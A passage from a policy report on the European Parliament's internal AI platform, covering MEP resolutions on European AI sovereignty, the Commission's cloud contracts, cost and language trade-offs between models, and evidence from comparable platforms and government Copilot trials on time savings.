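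Many MEPs had already concluded that Europe needs to build an advanced model of its own. In a debate on 19 May, described in Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* (2026), the main political groups warned about dependence on foreign companies for advanced models, naming Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The centre-right EPP, the centre-left S&D, the liberal Renew group and The Left called for a dedicated European strategy.

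### What did MEPs ask for in November?

MEPs went further in their resolution of 12 November 2026 and asked for European AI tools to be given priority, particularly within EU institutions. The resolution passed by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026) reports that MEPs also want the EU to scale up European technology and ensure "strategic autonomy across the AI value chain", which would include chips as well as models.

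The resolution is not legally binding, as Haberler's *Avrupa Parlamentosu yapay zekada insan denetimi çağrısını 405 oyla kabul etti* (2026) notes. It is an own-initiative text, in which the Parliament states a position without a proposal from the Commission. It does not oblige the Commission to buy anything, or the Parliament's administration to change the Hub's list of models. Still, two-thirds of the MEPs who voted supported it, and officials choosing software for those MEPs may find it awkward to ignore.

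The request for European tools was added after the first draft, which the Greek MEP Emmanouil Kefalogiannis wrote. That draft, *Σχέδιο έκθεσης σχετικά με τις θεσμικές πτυχές της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Κεφαλογιάννης, 2026), is dated 25 March and mentions EU sovereignty only in connection with the EU's international role in AI. The 405 votes were for the whole text, so they don't show how many MEPs would support this request on its own, or how many would give up ChatGPT for European tools.

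Giving European tools priority also doesn't mean using only European tools. The Hub could arguably satisfy the request by offering Mistral Small first and American models as alternatives. The resolution also proposes a "European Parliament AI observatory", a small unit to support the committees at no extra cost, which may give MEPs a way to follow this up. Under Kefalogiannis's draft, the observatory could help monitor the effects of AI systems used inside the Parliament, which would include the Hub.

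In an earlier resolution, passed by 471 votes to 68 with 71 abstentions, MEPs defined sovereignty partly as avoiding reliance on foreign actors and on single providers, according to the European Parliament's *European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure*. The Hub has models from four companies, which limits its reliance on any one provider, but it does badly on foreign reliance because most of its models are American. MEPs also urged the Commission to make switching cloud providers easier and to put advanced AI chips at the centre of its revision of the EU's chip law.

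### Is the switch to Qwant a useful precedent?

The Parliament has already replaced one American tool, Google search, with a European one. The French search engine Qwant became the default in the Parliament's Edge and Firefox browsers on 4 June 2026, a change that Reuters' *EU Parliament to switch to French search engine from Google* (2026) reported the day before. A spokesperson told Agence Europe that the change was part of wider efforts to reduce "dependence on non-European digital tools" and promote European services that respect privacy. Users can still choose another search engine, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament to use French search engine Qwant by default* (2026).

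The switch was modest. Edge and Firefox are American, and Qwant has long relied partly on results from Microsoft's Bing. The Parliament also took little risk, because anyone who gets poor results from Qwant can go back to Google in seconds.

The same approach would suit the Hub. It could open every new conversation with Mistral Small and let users switch models when the answer isn't good enough. Many people never change a default, so this would move a lot of routine work to a European model. If the Hub recorded how often people switched, and in which languages, the Parliament would learn where the European model falls short.

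### What do the Commission's cloud contracts offer?

The Parliament's press service said in July that the models on offer are under review. The Next Web links the review to the European Commission's recent contracts with cloud providers, through which open-source and European models are becoming available. No outcome is public.

The contracts date from April 2026. In *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026), the European Commission names four winners:

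- Post Telecom of Luxembourg, with the French companies OVHcloud and CleverCloud
- STACKIT, part of Germany's Schwarz Group
- Scaleway, part of France's Iliad Group
- Proximus of Belgium, with Mistral, Clarence and S3NS, a joint venture between Thales and Google Cloud

Leo Marchandon of Reuters put the value of the contracts at €180 million over six years. ITPro's *European Commission awards digital sovereignty contracts, backs Google Cloud involvement* reports that this is a maximum and that the services are for EU institutions, bodies, offices and agencies in general, so the Parliament should be able to use them. Spread evenly, the maximum is €30 million a year for all these organisations combined, covering every kind of cloud service.

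The Commission's announcement doesn't explicitly list AI models among the services. Mistral's place in the Proximus group and The Next Web's July report both suggest that the contracts cover some models. Scaleway and OVHcloud also sell access to open-weight models that run in their own data centres, though it is unclear whether the EU institutions can order that access under the contracts.

The Commission scored bidders' sovereignty on a scale from SEAL-0 (none) to SEAL-4, which requires a full European supply chain "from chips to software". Bidders needed at least SEAL-2, which means they comply with EU law without the customer having to add technical protections. Three of the four winners reached SEAL-3, which the Commission describes as immunity from supply disruption by non-EU parties. That description is generous, because only SEAL-4 requires European chips and none of the winners reached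 it.

The Proximus group, which includes Mistral, scored lowest of the four, at SEAL-2. Its partners use an environment built on Google Cloud technology but operated only by EU companies. According to The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026), the inclusion of Proximus signals that non-European technology can count as sovereign if it is controlled strictly enough. By that standard, Llama on the Parliament's own servers could reasonably count too.

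The main attraction of these contracts for the Hub is that they could add a European external model to its list, which has none. A European cloud company could host a model that the Parliament doesn't want to run itself, such as Mistral Large 3. That model has 675 billion parameters, so even at half a byte per parameter it takes up about 338 GB, more than half the memory of a server with eight 80 GB chips.

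### Which mix would work best?

The Parliament has three realistic options: keep the present mix, drop the external models, or drop the American ones.

| | Present mix | Local models only | European models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Highest, because of ChatGPT and Claude | Lower on difficult drafting | Lower, even with a large Mistral model |
| Languages | Good in all 24 with the external models | Probably poor in Irish and Maltese | Probably poor in Irish and Maltese |
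| Cost | Servers and usage fees | More servers, no usage fees | Servers, and fees for any rented models |
| Control | Full for local models, limited for external ones | Highest | Highest for local models, fairly high on a European cloud |

The Parliament would lose little by removing Llama, since Mistral Small did almost as well in the multiple-choice test of EU languages and needs far less memory. Removing GPT-OSS would probably matter more, because that model works through a problem in steps before it answers, which helps with complicated instructions. Mistral Small 3.2 was not built to do this, though Mistral has published other models that were.

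Losing ChatGPT and Claude would probably hurt much more. In the dialogue games, Mistral Large 3 trailed far behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, most of all in Maltese. The test didn't include newer Mistral models such as Mistral Small 4, so the gap may be smaller now, but it would have to shrink a great deal before a Maltese MEP's office could switch without noticing a drop in quality.

A group of European universities and companies has also trained EuroLLM, a family of open-weight models that covers all 24 official EU languages. These models are small and unlikely to match ChatGPT at difficult work, but the Parliament could test them for simple tasks in the languages where Mistral is weak.

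Mistral's list prices have generally been lower than Anthropic's, but the saving is probably too small to decide which models the Parliament uses. If 2,100 people each sent ten requests a day to Claude Sonnet on 220 working days a year, with an average of 3,000 tokens per request and 500 per answer, they would use about 13.9 billion input tokens and 2.3 billion output tokens. At Anthropic's 2025 list prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the Parliament would pay about $76,000 a year. If the requests were ten times as long, it would pay about $450,000. By comparison, a single server with eight high-end chips can cost several hundred thousand dollars, and the Parliament's annual budget is over €2 billion.

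The best argument for buying the strongest models, wherever they come from, is that if the Hub offered only weaker ones, some MEPs and assistants would go back to their personal ChatGPT accounts. The Parliament would then have less control than if it had offered ChatGPT itself. Weaker models would also be unfair to MEPs who work in languages such as Irish or Maltese. Since the Hub puts all its models behind one interface, the Parliament can replace a supplier later without retraining users.

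One argument for sovereignty is that the Parliament writes the laws that regulate OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A legislature is in an uncomfortable position when it relies on companies whose business it may vote to restrict. Even if no supplier made a threat, MEPs could worry about losing a tool that their offices use every day. European suppliers have interests too, and Mistral lobbied for lighter rules on general-purpose models while the EU was negotiating the AI Act in 2023. But a French company is subject to EU law and European courts, and a US president can't order it to stop serving a customer in Brussels.

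Supporters of "buy European" policies also argue that public contracts help local companies to catch up. The Hub alone could hardly do this, since even the $450,000 bill would be tiny for a company that can raise €1.7 billion in one round. The sums would be more meaningful if every EU institution and national ministry bought the same way, and the Parliament's example might encourage them to do so.

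A reasonable compromise would be to make Mistral Small the default, add a larger European model through the Commission's cloud contracts, and keep ChatGPT and Claude for work that isn't sensitive. The Parliament could then compare the models once a year on real parliamentary tasks in all 24 languages, and drop the American services when a European one does about as well. That could happen fairly soon for routine English work such as summaries. For Irish and Maltese, it may depend on whether someone pays for the extra training. The EU institutions are better placed than most to help because they have a huge archive of professional translations.

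## What have similar platforms in other public institutions achieved?

Similar platforms have attracted thousands of users, many of whom say they save time. The case for the Hub also depends on people no longer using public chatbots once they have an approved tool, but hardly any institution has measured whether this happens.

### The European Commission's GPT@EC

GPT@EC, the European Commission's platform, is the closest parallel to the Hub. It followed GPT@JRC, an experiment launched in mid-2023 by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's research department. *The Proof Is in the Eating* (De Longueville, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT@JRC grew from a prototype with some 500 users into a pilot open to other departments and EU institutions. By November 2024, 12,314 people had registered, including more than half of the JRC's roughly 3,000 staff.

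Those figures show strong interest, but someone who tried the platform once and went back to ChatGPT counts as much as a daily user.

The European Commission started GPT@EC as a pilot in October 2024. *Commission launches new general purpose AI tool GPT@EC* (European Commission, 2024) presented it as better than third-party tools because staff could use internal information without sharing it with outsiders. Users can choose among several models, as they can in the Hub.

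Mistral now supplies GPT@EC with external models, as Microsoft and Amazon do, according to the EDPS (2026) notice about its own staff's use of the platform. Mistral hosts these models itself, so the Commission already offers a European external model, which the Hub's beta lacks.

GPT@EC also has a setting for text the Commission labels "sensitive non-classified", meaning information that needs protection but isn't an official secret. GPT@EC never saves chats with that label in the user's history. GPT@JRC was stricter about where such text could be processed, and was designed to keep it out of the cloud entirely. A label like this lets the software treat sensitive text differently, although this presumably still depends on users labelling their text correctly.

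The Commission had the suppliers' abuse monitoring switched off for the cloud models and instead checks the traffic with a scanner on its own servers. According to the EDPS, the cloud companies do not store questions or answers, and their contracts bar them from looking at either. The Parliament could ask for the same terms for ChatGPT and Claude.

According to the notice, users can delete their chat history at any time, but the Commission's platform also records every question and answer for audit purposes. These logs are encrypted so that even system administrators can't read them, and they are kept for a year. If an EDPS employee deletes a chat, an encrypted copy may therefore remain for months.

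### Has anyone evaluated GPT@EC?

The published evaluations cover its predecessor, GPT@JRC, and provide little evidence. In April 2024 the JRC surveyed users about the platform's performance, usability and effect on their daily productivity. Only 560 people (10.2%) replied, and De Longueville and colleagues decided not to report the results because the sample could be badly biased.

Caution about the survey results was justified. Suppose 10% of the people surveyed replied, and 80% of those said that the platform saved them time. The true share among everyone surveyed could range from 8%, if none of the others saved time, to 98%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the true share would probably be below 80%, because people who like a tool are more likely to answer a survey about it.

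A later study, *Workplace Adoption of In-House GenAI Tools* (Fernandez Machado, Amaral-Garcia and Duch Brown, 2025), found that people used GPT@JRC mainly to improve texts and to learn. Users reported gains in productivity and quality, and regular users reported larger gains. Older users may see fewer benefits. Time savings were closely linked to how well people wrote their instructions, and employees asked for more training. These findings rest on users' own impressions, and regular use may not cause the larger gains, since people who find a tool helpful will use it more.

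The Commission has more data than it has publicised. In September 2025 Pieter Haeck, a Politico journalist, used the EU's access to documents rules to ask for statistics on the use of GPT@EC. The files the Commission released, listed in *GPT@EC* (Haeck, 2025), include a presentation called "AI Survey 2025". In June 2026 Zorloni (2026) asked for the share of employees who use the platform, any reported incidents and the indicators the Commission uses to judge the platform's success. The Commission sent contracts, order forms and guidelines, among other files. Two years after the launch, it doesn't seem to have announced how many active users GPT@EC has.

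### What have legislatures done?

In June 2023, the administration of the US House of Representatives allowed staff to use only one chatbot, the paid version of ChatGPT, and only for research and evaluation with non-sensitive data. In March 2024, it banned Microsoft's Copilot from House devices because House data might leak to cloud services the House had not approved. In September 2025, Speaker Mike Johnson announced that the House would introduce Copilot after all, with stronger data protection, and offer it to as many as 6,000 staff in a one-year pilot.

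Microsoft had by then developed versions of Copilot for government customers, so the reversal was not necessarily inconsistent. The European Parliament similarly switched off built-in AI features in February 2026 and was demonstrating its own platform by July.

In July 2025, Italy's Chamber of Deputies presented three narrower tools developed with universities: one to help officials research legislation, one to help deputies write amendments, and a chatbot that answers citizens' questions about deputies' work. The amendment tool is especially relevant to the European Parliament because a program made for one task can guide the user through the required format and check the result, which a general chatbot won't do unless asked. However, it could also increase the number of amendments.

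The Council of the EU tested QAnswer from December 2024 to September 2025. The QA Company, which sells the product, says that 104 people took part and that QAnswer runs on the Council's own infrastructure, so no sensitive data passes through outside servers. A pilot of that size provides little evidence of how the system would handle use by an entire institution.

| | GPT@EC | Council of the EU | US House | Italian Chamber |
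|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The Commission, with models from several companies | The QA Company | Microsoft | University teams |
| Hosting | Commission servers and three outside companies | The Council's own infrastructure | Microsoft's cloud | No public details |
| Permitted data | Internal, including sensitive non-classified | Sensitive data, according to the supplier | Non-sensitive only in 2023, later rules not fully public | No public details |
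| Disclosure rule | Human review, no known duty to label texts | None known | None known | None known |
| Measured use | No public figure for active users | 104 people in the pilot | Up to 6,000 licences on offer | No public figure |

The last row is the weakest because licences on offer and pilot places show only how many people could use a tool. None of the four institutions has published how many still used it after six months. The disclosure row, which covers whether people must say that they used AI, is nearly empty, so these institutions offer the Parliament no tested rule to copy.

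### How much time do AI assistants save?

The best evidence from governments comes from British trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs. In the largest trial, the Government Digital Service gave it to 20,000 civil servants from October to December 2024. They reported saving 26 minutes a day on average, and 82% said they would not want to go back to working without it.

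The Department for Business and Trade tested the same product over the same three months, with 1,000 licences, but its results were much less favourable. Most users were satisfied and also said they saved time, but the evaluators found no robust evidence that the department had become more productive.

They also watched some people do set tasks with and without Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better, though the time saved on emails was tiny. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They were slower at analysing data in Excel and made more mistakes. Few people took part in these observations, so the exact differences are unreliable, but the mixed pattern is plausible.

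The two results conflict less than the headlines suggested, because one department asked whether people felt they saved time, while the other also looked for a result. But usage data from the second trial cast some doubt on the reported saving of 26 minutes a day. Users there averaged 72 Copilot actions in three months, or 1.14 per working day, so each action would have to save about 23 minutes. That is possible for the summary of a long meeting, but not for the average email. Civil servants in the larger trial may have used Copilot more.

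A third British evaluation, by the Department for Work and Pensions, improved on the design by including staff who had no licence. The department asked both groups how long they spent on common tasks, adjusted for differences between the groups and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. Staff still had to estimate their own time, but they didn't have to imagine how long a task would have taken without AI.

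The table converts the main estimates to hours per five-day week and adds three studies of workers outside government or in the economy as a whole.

| Study | Participants | How researchers measured time | Saving per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 civil servants | Users' own estimates | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Department for Work and Pensions | About 3,500 licence holders, and staff without licences | Both groups' estimates of time per task | 1 hour 35 minutes |
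| European Central Bank | Euro area workers | Users' own estimates | 3 hours for the median user |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark | 25,000 workers in 11 occupations | Users' own estimates | About 1 hour |
| Dillon and colleagues | About 7,000 workers in 66 companies | Software logs | About 80 minutes, on email only |

Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reported the European Central Bank's figure in August. The figure is the most recent in the table, so better models may explain part of the difference. It also leaves out the roughly half of euro area workers who don't use AI, a third of whom said AI was irrelevant to their work.

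Dillon and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that some of the saving is real. They gave Copilot to a random half of the workers, so the two groups should have been alike in other respects, and measured time use from software records. Workers with access spent less time on email and seemed to finish documents somewhat faster, but spent as long in meetings as before. Some of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. Email time is also only a partial measure, because nobody knows what the workers did with the 80 minutes they saved.

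Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to Danish administrative records and found no effect of chatbots on workers' earnings or recorded hours. Their data end in 2024, when the models were much weaker, but a similar gap between time saved and results appeared in the Department for Business and Trade.

### Would the Parliament save time?

If AI lets a parliamentary assistant write ten amendments in the time five used to take, the assistant will correctly report saving time. But the translators and the committee secretariat will have twice as many amendments to process, and none of the trials above would have counted their extra hours.

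The wrong legal advice that an MEP got from ChatGPT created similar hidden work. If one lawyer spent the two days refuting it, that took about 15 hours, as much as 35 people save in a day at 26 minutes each. An evaluation of the Hub should therefore include the people who receive AI-assisted texts. It could track how long translation takes, how many amendments each committee handles and how often lawyers have to correct a reference.

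Copilot's results may not carry over to the Hub, because Copilot works inside the documents and emails that people already have open. The Hub, according to published descriptions, is a separate platform where users pick a model. GPT@JRC is closer to the Hub in design, but no one has published measured time savings for it.

### Do people give up public chatbots?

Some employees still use public chatbots, but nobody knows how many. *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 31 public servants and experts in eight administrations, including the Commission's IT department, conducted between March and November 2025. It found that in many cases employees moved freely between official and external tools, depending on convenience and the task.

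If the Hub is slower than ChatGPT or has no web search, it will lose users for tasks where speed or search matters. One interviewee described their organisation's tool as "basically a ChatGPT clone", which may be an advantage, since people don't have to learn anything new. The interviews give evidence that some people choose other tools for convenience, and why, but 31 interviews are too few to establish how common this is, and all the interviewees were experienced with AI.

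One case suggests that Commission staff still used public AI tools after the launch of GPT@EC. In November 2025, a year after the launch, the ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman that a Commission reply to an access to documents request contained at least one link generated with ChatGPT. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* quotes a spokesperson saying that the Commission has its own GPT tool and that "there is always human oversight". ChatGPT commonly adds a tag with its name to the links it supplies, which probably revealed the link's origin. OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud would not normally add this tag, so the employee had most likely used the public version of ChatGPT.

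That employee may not have broken a rule. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the use of online generative artificial intelligence tools* allowed staff to use public tools for information that was already public, but barred them from copying the output directly into public documents. The Commission has since revised the guidelines, most recently in May 2025, according to its spokesperson. Using ChatGPT to find a public web page does little harm to confidentiality, but it shows that having an approved tool doesn't stop staff from using others.

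The opposite claim, that people use public tools because they lack a safe internal one, is just as poorly documented. USF's *AI in EU Civil Service* (2026), a presentation by a federation of EU staff unions, says that employees under deadline pressure often turn to unauthorised tools when they have no secure alternative. This is plausible, but the slides give no data for it. In the Danish study, 83% of workers used chatbots where the employer encouraged it, compared with 47% where it did not, which indirectly supports the idea that employers can influence behaviour. But these figures only show whether people use AI at all, and encouragement may increase the use of public chatbots too.

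The Parliament could answer this question better than anyone has so far by opening the Hub to some randomly chosen offices a few months before the others. It could count how many work devices in each group connect to ChatGPT's public website. Hub requests come from the Parliament's server, so they wouldn't distort the count. Suppose 500 devices in each group connected on a typical day before the launch. If the number then fell to 300 in the offices with the Hub and to 450 in the others, the Hub would account for a reduction of 150, and the other 50 would reflect something else, such as a new warning to staff. The count would miss private phones, which an anonymous survey could partly cover.

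### What does the Inter-Parliamentary Union recommend?

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the worldwide organisation of national parliaments, published *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* in December 2024. The guidelines are advisory. The European Parliament is an associate member of the IPU.

The IPU recommends that parliaments start with small, low-risk projects and set up clear governance before they expand. It also advises them to assess the risks of each system, train members and staff, and keep people in charge of decisions. Its ethical principles include privacy, transparency, accountability and fairness.

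The Hub compares reasonably well on the first steps. The Parliament has tested a beta before opening it to everyone, and the July workshops were for both MEPs and staff. Keeping some models on its own servers also fits the IPU's emphasis on privacy. But a general chatbot for people who write laws is not obviously a low-risk place to start. The archive assistant better fit the advice to start with low-risk uses, but the Parliament did no data protection impact assessment for it.

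The Parliament was late to govern its use of AI. Thousands of people there used AI every day before committee chairs asked for guidelines, and in November the Secretary-General was still promising them. The Inter-Parliamentary Union advises parliaments to first decide who is responsible.

Transparency is the largest gap, because the Parliament has published little about the Hub. The eight-page EDPS notice on GPT@EC shows that an institution can publish more. It covers the suppliers, what each can see and how long the logs are kept.
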